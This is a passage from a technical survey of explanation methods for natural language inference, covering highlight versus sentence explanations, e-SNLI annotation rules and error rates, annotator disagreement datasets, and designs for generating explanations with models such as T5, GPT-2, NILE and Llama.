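2. Score each pair of words, one from the premise and one from the hypothesis, by averaging the attention weights between them in both directions.
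3. Draw a network in which the words are points and the scores are the strengths of the lines between them.
4. Run the Louvain algorithm, which divides the network into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups.
5. Within each group, join neighbouring premise words into one span and neighbouring hypothesis words into another, and link the two.
6. Score the link by averaging the scores of the word pairs it contains.

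Shapley scores can replace attention in step 2. The score for word i given word j uses the same sum as before, but only over subsets that include j. The pair's score is the average of the scores for i given j and j given i.

Sun reports scores for the three kinds of highlight on e-SNLI with T5, a language model trained to predict the labels. The random choices in the table have as many words as the highlights beside them. The leads are calculated from the reported scores, which are not on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

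| Highlight | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Random | Lead | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Random | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 3.809 | 2.559 | 1.250 | 4.848 | 5.301 | 0.453 |
| Word pairs | 4.730 | 3.877 | 0.853 | 4.904 | 6.012 | 1.108 |
| Span pairs | 4.819 | 4.193 | 0.626 | 1.003 | 2.615 | 1.612 |

Span pairs score best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but on comprehensiveness they beat random words by only half as much as single words do. Random selections the size of span pairs also score higher than random selections the size of single words, presumably because they include more of the text. On sufficiency, span pairs have a real advantage, since they beat random words by the widest margin.

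An earlier comparison in the thesis, which held the number of words equal, supports the same conclusion. Across twelve combinations of model, dataset and scoring method, single words were the most comprehensive in seven and word pairs in the other five. Span pairs were the most sufficient in seven of the twelve. Sun suggests that spans include surrounding words that make the text more coherent but don't contribute to the label. Span pairs also usually helped a second network the most in predicting the model's labels.

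Choosing the right links is harder than choosing the right words. For the SpanEx dataset, Ray Choudhury and colleagues had people link spans in SNLI pairs, and Sun used 3,865 of these pairs to check the methods. Span pairs extracted from BERT with attention had an agreement score of 78.3% when only the words had to match and 57.4% when the links had to match too. Random choices scored 77.0% and 33.8%, so attention was better than chance at finding links but barely better at finding words. With Shapley scores, agreement on links was 30.2%, which is below chance.

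Even a perfect link leaves most of the argument unstated. Linking "dog" with "animal" shows that the model related the two words, but not whether one supports the other, or in which direction. Linking "holds a stick" with "empty-handed" doesn't explain that someone holding a stick has something in their hands. In the guitar pair, the premise doesn't mention college. Because every link needs a span from each sentence, the method must either link "to pay for college" to something irrelevant or leave it out.

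Developers could label the links, for example with "is a kind of" or "conflicts with", to show how "dog" relates to "animal". But "dog is a kind of animal" is already a short explanation sentence, and adding the effect of "no" or the fact about hands would make it longer.

### How much each form reveals about the label

Two papers have tried to measure highlights and sentences on the same scale, by asking how much each reveals about the label. Perez and colleagues used description length, the number of bits needed to send a list of labels to someone who already has the sentence pairs. The sender and receiver train identical models on the labels sent so far and use them to predict the next one. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, sending it costs about 0.15 bits. If the model can only guess among three labels, it costs about 1.58 bits. The total is:

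L = Σ −log₂ pₙ(yₙ | xₙ)

Here xₙ is the nth pair, yₙ its label and pₙ the model trained on the labels before it. Adding a highlight or an explanation to the input is useful if it reduces L. Because L includes the loss on the early labels, information can reduce L by helping a model learn from few examples as well as by raising its final accuracy.

Perez and colleagues applied this to 10,000 random e-SNLI pairs. They put asterisks around the words people had highlighted, or placed the human explanation before the hypothesis. For each batch of labels, they used whichever of ten models gave the shortest code, and retrained the models only between batches to save time.

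Highlights and sentences both greatly shortened the code, but highlights shortened it more. Keeping only the highlighted words worked almost as well as keeping the whole input with highlights. Keeping only the unhighlighted words worked little better than showing the pattern of asterisks with no words. Perez and colleagues conclude that the sentences are useful but harder for a model to exploit than highlights.

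This result favours highlights, but part of their advantage over sentences may come from how people made them. The annotators already knew the label, and e-SNLI's rules prohibited marking premise words in neutral pairs, so an unmarked premise suggests "neutral" without giving a reason. This clue cannot account for the whole benefit of highlighting, because the pattern of asterisks was much less useful alone than together with the words.

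Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, compared human highlights from e-SNLI with sentences by ChatGPT, which they prompted with the pair, its label and the word "because". They turned each explanation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and trained classifiers to predict the label from it. Their measure is:

I(E → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | E)

H(Y) is the classifier's average loss when given random noise, and H(Y | E) is its average loss when given the explanation. A larger drop from H(Y) to H(Y | E) means the explanation provides more information about the label.

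Whether sentences or highlights scored higher depended on the embedding. With RoBERTa's embedding, sentences scored 0.0321 nats and highlights 0.0105. With OpenAI's, sentences scored −0.0018 and highlights 0.0029. Three equally common labels carry about 1.10 nats of information, so even the highest score is only about 3% of the maximum. ChatGPT had seen the label before writing the sentences, so such low scores are hard to believe as a measure of what the sentences reveal. The negative score can only be an estimation error, because the amount of information can't be below zero. The paper's text also ranks OpenAI's embedding above RoBERTa's for sentences, which contradicts these figures. The comparison gives little reason to prefer sentences or highlights.

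Revealing the label is a poor test of an explanation. The sentence "The label is contradiction" would score perfectly on both measures but explain nothing. A highlight can also help a classifier choose the right label while leaving a person unsure why that label is right.

### The case for highlights

One advantage of highlights over sentences is that they cannot introduce a false fact, because every word in a highlight comes from the input. The sentence "The adult is gripping the stick with both hands", for example, sounds like a good reason for the contradiction, but nothing in the premise supports "both".

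Highlights are also easier to test than sentence explanations. Researchers can delete the highlighted words and run the model again to see whether the label changes, which is a direct but imperfect test. Sun points out that they cannot do this with a sentence explanation, because it is not part of the input. Tests of sentence explanations have to be less direct, and researchers still disagree about what those tests measure.

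However, readers can add false content to a highlight. Schuff and colleagues note that people may fill gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions about what is plausible. Someone who sees "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed" highlighted will probably think of hands, and may assume the model made the same connection.

A fluent sentence makes that mistake easier because it already contains the argument. For the model that relies on "empty-handed" alone, an accurate highlight would leave the premise unmarked, so a developer could see that something was wrong. A developer who read a sentence about sticks and hands instead would have no sign of the problem.

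## Deciding what a good explanation sentence contains

Highlighted words don't state the argument for a label, so an explanation sentence has to. Before collecting or generating such sentences, a developer must decide what they should contain. Camburu and colleagues set rules for this when they hired crowd workers to write the e-SNLI explanations, and those rules are a useful starting point for a specification.

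### The rules for e-SNLI

Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and had to explain why the label held. The worker began by highlighting the words that seemed essential, then wrote a sentence using them. The requirements depended on the label:

| Label | Words to highlight | What the sentence had to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that is not in the premise |
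| Contradiction | At least one in each sentence | At least one conflict |
| Neutral | Only words in the hypothesis | At least one unsupported element |

Checks in the worker's browser blocked the most obvious failures. An explanation needed at least three words and could not copy the premise or the hypothesis. It had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words with the same spelling, since requiring all of them might have forced workers to write ungrammatical sentences. It also had to include words the worker had not highlighted, because a correct explanation should state a link between the highlighted ones.

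Other rules relied on the workers' judgement. Workers were to focus on what was not obvious and skip anything the two sentences shared. The explanation also had to be self-contained, so that it made sense to someone who had not read the pair. "Anyone can knit, not just women" meets this rule, but "It cannot be inferred they are women" does not, because the reader can't tell who "they" are.

The explanation for the stick pair, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", fits these rules well. It leaves out "walking away", which the rules allow because one conflict is enough for a contradiction. An explanation of an entailment has to cover more, because a hypothesis follows from the premise only if every part of it does.

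The rule is too weak for neutral pairs, because showing that a hypothesis might not be true leaves open whether it is false. For example, "Holding a stick does not imply walking away" identifies an unsupported element, as a neutral explanation should, but the stick pair is a contradiction.

The self-containment rule is also open to question. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 explanation datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) warn against requiring it of every valid explanation. An explanation must be self-contained if a network has to choose the label from it alone, as in the explain-then-predict design that Camburu and colleagues used, but not if it is for a fact-checker who can see both sentences.

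### Quality control and error rates

Many workers met the rules without explaining anything. They filled in templates such as these:

- Entailment: "[premise] implies [hypothesis]"
- Neutral: "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]"
- Contradiction: "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]"

Camburu and colleagues listed 56 templates of this kind. They searched the dataset for explanations that were fewer than ten single-character changes away from a template, and had people rewrite them. These made up 11% of all explanations.

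The rewritten dataset still largely follows 28 other templates, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that this isn't necessarily a fault, because explanations of NLI labels may naturally have a regular structure. A specification can ban templates like "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", which repeat both sentences in full and give no reason, and still allow ones like "X is another form of Y", which pick out two phrases and state how they are related.

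Camburu and colleagues measured the quality of the dataset by grading 1,000 random explanations on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation that gave only k of the n arguments it needed scored k/n, and an uninformative one scored 0.

They applied the same scoring to explanations written by their networks, one of which shows how it works. The premise describes three young men in hoods who are standing in a street and facing the camera. The hypothesis is "Three hood wearing people pose for a picture", and the label is entailment. By Camburu and colleagues' count, the explanation needs three arguments, which are presumably these:

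1. Young men are people.
2. Men in hoods are wearing hoods.
3. Men who stand facing a camera are posing for a picture.

One network explained only that the three young men are people, so it scored 1/3. An explanation that gave only the third argument, the step a reader is most likely to doubt, would also score 1/3, because the score counts arguments without weighting them by importance.

On this scale, the error rate was 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs. Camburu and colleagues report an overall rate of 9.62%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. SNLI has roughly equal numbers of each label, so a random sample should give an overall rate of about 12%. The rate could be 9.62% only if fewer than one in five of the sampled pairs were entailments.

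Entailment was the hardest label to explain, partly because workers had an incentive to write short answers and often gave one argument where several were needed. This mistake affects only entailment, since the rules require just one argument for the other labels.

Another reason is that many entailed hypotheses are little more than shortened premises, which tempted workers to repeat them as explanations. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, gives an example in which the premise says that men in green hats "appear to be attending a gay pride festival" and the hypothesis says that men are attending a festival. The worker's explanation was "The men are attending the festival." It leaves out the word "appear", which is the only real gap between the premise and the hypothesis.

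A few prolific workers can also give a dataset their own habits, which a model may then learn. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite e-SNLI as an example, because the original paper gives an average of 860 explanations for each of 6,325 workers. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gives the average as 86. An average of 860 would mean over five million explanations, about nine times as many as the dataset contains. Even with the lower average, some people must have written far more than 86, because the standard deviation is 403. In CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for common-sense questions, the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" explains 529 different answers, and Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that one person wrote them all.

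### Why there is rarely one right explanation

Even careful annotators word explanations of the same pair differently. Camburu and colleagues compared three explanations of each test pair using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. The third explanation scored only 22.51 against the other two. One of their networks scored 22.40, although most of its explanations were wrong. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and graded explanations by hand.

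The differences go beyond wording, as the sweatshirt and tank top pair showed. Anyone specifying what an explanation should contain can use the eight types of reasoning in *LITEX* to describe them. Quotation marks in the table show the annotators' own words.

| Type | What the reason relies on | Pair, shortened | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Who or what a phrase refers to | A naked man rides a bike. / A person is biking. | "The person biking in the hypothesis is the naked man." |
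| Syntactic | A change of sentence structure | Two women walk along a downtown street. / The women were walking downtown. | The hypothesis rephrases the premise. |
| Semantic | The meanings of words | A man wears a red plaid hat. / A man is in a hat. | "A red plaid hat is a specific type of hat." |
| Pragmatic | What the text implies without stating it | A girl takes off her shoes. / The girl is barefoot. | "If a girl takes off her shoes, then she becomes barefoot" |
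| Absence of mention | Information missing from the premise | A man stands by a railing. / The railing is by a frozen lake. | "It does not say anything about there being a lake." |
| Logical structure conflict | Numbers, times or conditions that exclude each other | Two guys cross an overpass. / Three men sit and talk. | "Three is not two." |
| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts | People get drunk at a house party. / People are by a pool. | "Not all houses have swimming pools." |
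| Inferential knowledge | Norms, customs and typical causes | A girl wears a blue dress. / She is a flower girl at a wedding. | A blue dress doesn't make her a flower girl. |

Some of the types differ only slightly. The premise about the girl doesn't mention a wedding, just as the premise about the railing doesn't mention a lake, yet the two explanations belong to different types. The two annotators who tested the system still agreed closely overall, but less so on factual knowledge. One put 23 explanations in that type, and the other agreed on only 65% of those.

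Most of the 1,002 pairs had explanations of more than one type, and 139 had three or more types. Requiring the "correct" type of reasoning for each pair would therefore exclude many explanations that people consider good. The types are more useful for checking whether a collection is too uniform, and developers also use them to prompt models for more varied explanations.

### When annotators disagree about the label

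The workers who wrote e-SNLI had to justify labels that other people had chosen. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that if a worker doubted a label, the explanation was a hypothesis at best and a guess at worst. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) avoided this problem by having annotators explain their own labels. Their dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations for 122 pairs from MNLI, with at least ten per pair. The 48 annotators could choose more than one label.

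In one pair, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the premise was about winter, not summer. Another chose contradiction, reasoning that someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. A third chose neutral because the same person might complain about the heat too. The first two annotators agreed on the label but made different assumptions about whether the sentences described the same season.

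Jiang and colleagues found such differences behind the same label in about 13% of pairs, compared with 61% in *LITEX*. They counted explanations as different only if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions, whereas *LITEX* counted any difference in type. The datasets also differ, so neither figure is a general rate.

Disagreement about the label can also come from simple mistakes, and explanations help to find them. For the VariErr dataset, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, used two rounds:

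1. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI pairs and wrote a sentence for each label they chose, 1,933 in total.
2. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each sentence made sense for its label. They saw all the sentences without names, including their own.

A label counts as an error if everyone who chose it rejects their own explanation of it. For example, one premise is that a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the premise gives the price in cents, not dollars. In the second round, the annotator rejected this explanation, though two others accepted it. Only the neutral label survived, on the grounds that the premise gives a low price but no maximum.

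By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the pairs (15%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that 188 pairs (37.6%) contained errors identified by the annotators who made them. That figure presumably counts rejected explanations, because 129 labels cannot account for errors in 188 pairs. The method can miss a mistake that an annotator keeps making, and it may wrongly flag a reasonable label if the other explanations sway the annotator who gave it. Even after the second round, the pairs had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement was not due to errors that annotators recognised.

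*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the LiveNLI and VariErr explanations into the eight types. Agreement with a second annotator was again high (kappas of 0.828 and 0.792). Annotators favoured different types of explanation. Among four LiveNLI annotators who had labelled mostly the same pairs, one relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%.

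They also found annotators who gave the same type of reason for different labels. In one example, the premise describes an author's hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose neutral because the premise doesn't say whether they were plausible. Another chose contradiction and wrote "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." That is a good argument for neutral, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is false. A specification should require the explanation to support its own label rather than just count against another one.

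Hong and colleagues report that annotators who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label, but those who chose the same label more often gave different types of reason. This is partly due to how the types are defined, since "absence of mention" almost always leads to the neutral label. Even so, it is easier to predict a person's label from their reasoning than to predict their reasoning from their label.

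*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the VariErr annotators with language models. Four Llama and Qwen models wrote explanations for all three labels of each pair, then scored how well each explanation supported its label. If every explanation of a label scored below a threshold, the label counted as an error.

The prompt allowed the models to skip unreasonable labels, but three of the four generated explanations for every label of every pair, and the fourth did so for nearly all of them. People had explained an average of 1.76 labels per pair. A fluent explanation is therefore very weak evidence that a label is right.

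The models' scores were better evidence, though still weak. Zuo and colleagues ranked the VariErr labels by score and checked the ranking against the errors that annotators had identified. The best set-up, in which Llama-3.3-70B saw the explanations from all four models, had an average precision of 26.8%, compared with 22.8% for an existing method that didn't use explanations and 14.7% for random ranking. No other set-up beat the existing method. Removing the errors found by the best set-up before training RoBERTa raised its F1 from 62.5% to 67.6%, while removing the errors found by people lowered it to 61.3%. However, RoBERTa's label probabilities moved further from the proportions of 100 people who chose each label, so the benefit depends on the measure.

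The right explanation also depends on the evidence, even for one person. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had the same five people judge each of 225 hypotheses against a caption and later against the photo it described. They then compared each person's two explanations for the 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed, which gave 850 pairs. In 234 pairs, the person kept both the label and the reason. In another 157, the person kept the label but changed the reason, which a comparison of labels alone would have missed.

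### Choices in writing a specification

The number of reasons an explanation needs depends on whether they work together or can each justify the label alone. In the pair about the men in hoods, the explanation needs all three arguments. In the sweatshirt pair, either reason could be enough, so a reader may need only the more convincing one. A test set should include several reference explanations for each pair, because an evaluator with only one may mark down a valid explanation that differs from it. E-SNLI has three explanations for each validation and test pair but only one for each training pair. Where annotators reasonably disagree, a developer may also want to preserve each person's way of reasoning. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) does this by using VariErr to generate explanations specific to each annotator.

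There is no natural point at which to stop adding background knowledge. Valentino and colleagues examined a six-sentence explanation of why changes in the environment don't affect a bean plant's type of seed. It came from a dataset of school science questions and included the sentence "A bean plant is a kind of plant." When they translated the explanation into logic, it still lacked a step: if a change in the environment affects a trait, then the environment affects that trait. Few readers would notice that this step was missing, and most could do without the sentence about bean plants.

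For human readers, a sensible rule is to state any fact they might not think of or might dispute. For the stick pair, that means mentioning the hands but not that both sentences describe the same adult. For the funeral pair, it means stating the norm about wearing white. A formal check needs more of the argument spelled out, though a theorem prover can help find and repair the gaps.

The remaining choice is whether to explain why the other labels are wrong. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (2021) describes such explanations as answers to "Why P rather than Q?" and cites evidence that people explain their decisions to each other this way. These explanations can also be shorter, because they need to cover only what separates P from Q. For the stick pair, the useful contrast is between contradiction and neutral, and the label is contradiction because a hand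 holding a stick isn't empty.

Explaining why a pair is neutral includes explaining why it is neither entailment nor contradiction. In the guitar pair, "The premise doesn't say why he is playing" rules out entailment, and adding "but he could be earning money for college" rules out contradiction. The explanation should include both reasons, since the models in *EVADE* could generate arguments for almost any label. Wiegreffe and Marasović knew of no dataset of contrastive explanation sentences in 2021, so a developer who wanted such sentences would probably have had to collect them.

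None of these choices makes the explanation describe the model's reasoning. Human explanations give human reasons, and Tan cites psychological research showing that people often misreport how they reached a judgement. In admissions decisions, for example, they can use legitimate information to justify a preference based on race. LiveNLI and VariErr bring explanations closer to the reasons of the people who chose the labels, but a model trained to imitate those explanations may choose its own labels differently.

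## Generating the sentence with a model

A developer who knows what an explanation should contain still has four choices about how to generate it. The developer must decide whether the model that labels the pair also writes the sentence or a separate model does, and whether the sentence comes before or after the label. The other two choices are what the writing model receives as input and what it is trained on.

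### Who writes the sentence

The simplest arrangement is for the labelling model to write its own explanation. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues built this by adding a writing component to InferSent, an existing NLI network:

1. An LSTM reads each sentence in both directions and turns it into a list of 4,096 numbers, u for the premise and v for the hypothesis.
2. The network joins these into one longer list, f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]. The last two parts are the differences and the products of matching numbers.
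3. A small classifier chooses a label from f.
4. A second LSTM, called the decoder, writes the explanation word by word. It starts from the label and receives f again at every step.

During training the decoder starts from the correct label, but when the trained model is used it starts from the label the classifier predicts. If the classifier wrongly labels the stick pair neutral, the decoder will probably write an explanation for the neutral label.

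Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · L(label) + (1 − α) · L(explanation)

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right output. The explanation loss is a sum over every word, so it is much larger than the label loss, and α corrects for this. Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation pairs.

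Generating explanations barely lowered the network's accuracy. It labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for InferSent alone. But most of the explanations were wrong. Of the first 100 test pairs, the network labelled 80 correctly, and only 34.68% of the explanations for those 80 were correct, counting partial credit, so about 28 of the 100 pairs had both a correct label and a correct explanation. For example, for a premise about firefighters leaving a subway station, the network wrote that they could not put out "a fire station" and a fire at the same time.

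Two years later, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used the same arrangement without a special architecture in *WT5?!*. They put the word "explain" before the pair and trained T5, a language model that takes text as input and outputs text, to produce the label, then the word "explanation:", then the sentence. Without "explain", T5 gave only the label.

The largest version of T5, with 11 billion parameters, labelled 92.3% of the e-SNLI test pairs correctly. Crowd workers then judged whether its explanations supported its labels on 100 pairs. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They accepted 90% of T5's explanations and 78% of the human-written ones in e-SNLI.

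This is weak evidence that T5 explains better than people do. The workers compared each explanation with the label T5 had predicted, so a good argument for a wrong label could pass. In a larger comparison, *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected ratings from 290 crowd workers for the human explanations and for those of seven models, including the large T5. The ratings of the human explanations did not differ significantly from those of any model, and T5 did not differ significantly from much weaker models. Yes-or-no ratings on e-SNLI therefore seem too coarse to rank good systems.

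The alternative is to have a separate model write the sentence. This model can explain the labels of any classifier, including one that cannot produce text. But without some access to the classifier's internal workings, it can only explain why the label might be right.

### Which comes first

In Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict system, as noted earlier, a second network chose the label from the explanation alone.

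This can work only if explanations reveal their labels. To test this, Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on human explanations without the sentence pairs, and it predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test set. Still, the same explanation can fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but it also explains why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park."

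One version of the writing network used attention. Before writing each word, its decoder compared its current state with every word in the premise and, separately, every word in the hypothesis. It then took a weighted average of the words in each sentence, with most weight on those that matched best. The other version had no attention and relied on the fixed list f.

| 2018 system | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
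|---|---|---|
| Label first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first, no attention | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The explanation figures come from the first 100 test pairs, so each could easily be off by ten percentage points. The first figure counts only correctly labelled pairs. Camburu and colleagues don't say whether the other two do, although a later paper lists the 64.27% as a share of correctly labelled pairs.

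The large gap in explanation quality does not show that explaining first is better. Camburu and colleagues chose the label-first network for its label accuracy, but trained and chose the explanation-first networks only for the quality of their explanations. The best of these also used attention, which the label-first network lacked.

Schuff and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same language model, GPT-2, both to give the label first and to give the explanation first. Label accuracy was again about two points lower when the explanation came first. The explanations were also less like the human ones, with a BLEU score of 21.70 compared with 26.90 for label first. BLEU is a poor measure of explanation quality, but this result doesn't support the idea that explaining first produces better sentences.

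Accuracy fell much more when Siegel and colleagues prompted Llama-2 models, which they had not trained on e-SNLI. Each prompt contained a short description of the task, 20 random e-SNLI examples with labels and explanations, and the new pair. Only the order of the label and explanation changed.

| Model | Label first | Explanation first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 networks (with attention if explanation first) | 83.96% | 81.71% | −2.3 |
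| GPT-2, trained on e-SNLI | 89.70% | 87.89% | −1.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, prompted | 57.7% | 47.6% | −10.1 |
| Llama-2 13B, prompted | 67.1% | 55.5% | −11.6 |
| Llama-2 70B, prompted | 85.5% | 74.9% | −10.6 |

The loss from explaining first did not shrink as the Llama-2 models grew, but it was specific to NLI. On two common-sense tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.4.

Writing out reasoning before an answer is a well-known way to improve language models, but Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) show in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that the benefit depends heavily on the task. They asked four models to reason step by step before answering, without giving them any examples. Average accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 24.6% to 80.9%, but accuracy on e-SNLI stayed almost the same (59.3% without the reasoning and 59.1% with it).

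One likely reason is that a mathematics problem has intermediate results, which the model can write down and use later, while the stick pair has almost none. A short explanation of the pair mostly states a reason for a conclusion, and a model that starts with the wrong reason will tend to end with the wrong label.

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, go further and argue that explain-then-predict has the order backwards. To explain the correct label, the first network has to work out what that label is. Human explanations also have a recognisable form for each label, such as "X does not imply Y" for neutral pairs, so the second network can read the label from the form and ignore the content. The first network therefore in effect chooses and justifies the label in one step.

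Results are similar for *discourse relation recognition*, the task of identifying how two pieces of text connect, for example as cause and effect. *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs* (2026) reports that explanations generated without the label were often inconsistent, and that using them as extra input made classification significantly worse.

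For a developer who mainly needs accurate NLI labels, the evidence favours putting the label before the explanation. But that evidence comes from older models, and a model that reasons at length before its visible answer has already produced some explanation, whichever order the answer uses. Higher label accuracy also doesn't show that an order gives more faithful explanations.

### Writing an explanation for every label

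Kumar and Talukdar's own system, NILE, avoids the choice by writing three explanations and then deciding between them:

1. Three copies of GPT-2, each trained on the explanations for one label, write one explanation each.
2. A second model, based on RoBERTa, reads the pair with each explanation and scores how well they fit.
3. The system outputs the label with the highest score and the explanation written for it.

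For the stick pair, the three candidates might be:

- Entailment: "An adult holding a stick is walking away."
- Neutral: "An adult holding a stick may not be walking away."
- Contradiction: "Someone holding a stick is not empty-handed."

The selector should reject the first because it is false, and the second because it doesn't show that the hypothesis could be true.

NILE's test accuracy was 90.7% to 90.9%, depending on how the selector combined the scores. An ordinary classifier reached 91.5%, with the explanation matching its label attached afterward. When Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt the 2018 explain-then-predict system with the newer language models, it reached 86.2%.

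Five annotators judged the explanations for the first 100 test pairs. On average, they accepted 82.4 from the best version of NILE and 71.2 from the rebuilt system. Nearly all of NILE's advantage came from better labels, since it labelled 91 pairs correctly and the rebuilt system labelled 77. For both systems, the number of accepted explanations was just over 90% of the number of correct labels.

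NILE did give better explanations on unfamiliar text. Kumar and Talukdar ran the same systems, without further training, on 100 pairs from MNLI, which covers many kinds of writing. NILE labelled 64 pairs correctly and gave correct explanations for about 46 of them, while the rebuilt system labelled 48 correctly and gave correct explanations for about 23. The 2018 label-first network had done far worse on this kind of transfer, with correct explanations for only 1.92% of the pairs it labelled correctly. Most of the rest were nonsense or off topic.

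A selector that takes the explanations as input may not use their content. It could identify an entailment-style sentence by its form, then predict from the premise and hypothesis alone whether the pair is an entailment. Kumar and Talukdar tested this by replacing each explanation with a random one of the same type, written for a different pair. If the selector relied on the content, its accuracy should have fallen sharply, but for one version it fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%.

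The fix was to add mismatched explanations to the training data and train the selector to score them lower than the right ones. After that, the same swap reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, which is close to chance. The selector now depended on the content of the explanations, though the three models that wrote them could still have learned shortcuts.

### What the writer sees

A writer needs both sentences. Camburu and colleagues' hypothesis-only network, for example, wrote fewer than seven correct explanations for 100 test pairs.

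Most models that generate explanations also take a label as input, which keeps the explanation consistent with the answer. But a capable model can write a plausible explanation for any label, as the models in *EVADE* did for almost every pair.

Schuff and colleagues tried adding background knowledge from COMET, a model that generates common-sense facts about a phrase. For a sentence about a dog walking in the snow, COMET might produce "effect of freeze". Adding such facts slightly reduced their network's label accuracy, from 89.20% to 88.97%, and its BLEU score, from 19.71 to 18.84. GPT-2, which was trained on ordinary text before e-SNLI, had much higher BLEU scores without added facts.

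Another option is to tell the model what kind of reason to give. *LITEX* tested this with its eight types of reasoning. In one version, the model was given a single prompt to choose all the suitable types and write explanations for each. In the other, it chose the types in one step and wrote the explanations in the next. All the prompts included the correct label.

The cosine similarities below extend the earlier comparison of prompts with and without highlights. Cosine similarity measures how closely the embeddings of two explanations point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

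| What the prompt adds to the pair and label | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v3 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.556 | 0.428 | 0.466 |
| Words highlighted by the model | 0.554 | 0.464 | 0.367 |
| Words highlighted by people | 0.549 | 0.463 | 0.453 |
| Types of reasoning, one step | 0.608 | 0.556 | 0.505 |
| Types of reasoning, two steps | 0.593 | 0.544 | 0.609 |

The types of reasoning helped all three models. In the earlier comparison, the models had chosen the highlights themselves, which left open whether better highlights would help. Using human highlights instead did not help GPT-4o. DeepSeek-v3's score rose to 0.551 when the highlighted words were marked with asterisks in the text rather than listed by position.

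Some of the gain from the types may come from the example explanations, since those prompts included one for each type and the label-only prompt had none. The models may have been copying the style of e-SNLI as well as using the types.

Similarity is also a poor measure of whether an explanation is correct. "Every dog is an animal" and "Every animal is a dog" share almost all their words and would probably score as very similar, but only the first is true. A correct explanation that none of the three annotators thought of could score badly. Similarity to human explanations is not evidence of faithfulness either.

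The problem appears in one of the paper's own examples, where the premise describes a person standing outside, working a machine, with a pile of coconuts on the ground. The hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. Prompted with the types, GPT-4o wrote that standing outside "implies proximity to the objects on the ground". This is false, since a person outside can be far from most things on the ground.

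Yet the coconut pair was a success by another of the paper's measures. Hong and colleagues plotted the explanations as points on a plane and drew the smallest outline that enclosed the model's points. All the human explanations for this pair fell inside the outline, which happened for 10.7% of pairs when GPT-4o used the types and 1.9% when it had only the label. But asking for several types of reason should spread the points out and enlarge the outline, whether or not the reasons are good.

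### What the writer learns from

The early systems were trained on all or nearly all of e-SNLI. Kumar and Talukdar removed explanations that repeated an entire premise or hypothesis, which left about 532,000 training examples.

A pre-trained model needs far fewer explanations. Narang and colleagues kept all the SNLI labels but reduced the number of explanations to as few as 100. T5's label accuracy stayed about the same, and its BLEU score fell but stayed above that of the best 2018 system. T5 could also explain pairs from MNLI, a dataset without explanations. After it trained on e-SNLI explanations and MNLI labels together, crowd workers accepted 82% of its explanations for MNLI pairs.

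With larger language models, a developer can skip training and put a few examples in the prompt. Dhaini and colleagues tested whose explanations to use in those examples. They gave each of four models six e-SNLI examples that it had previously got wrong, with the explanation before the label in each. They then averaged the label accuracy over the models and five runs.

| Examples in the prompt | Label accuracy on e-SNLI |
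|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Labels only | 72.4% |
| Labels and human explanations | 72.6% |
| Labels and the model's own explanations | 71.1% |
| Labels and GPT-4o-mini's explanations | 70.1% |
| Labels and o3-mini's explanations | 60.8% |

The examples in the prompt helped a great deal, but adding explanations to them did not help further, and explanations from o3-mini removed nearly all the benefit. On two other tasks, sarcasm and true-or-false logic, o3-mini's explanations raised accuracy by more than 20 points over labels alone, so a developer should test explanations on NLI itself before adding them to a prompt.

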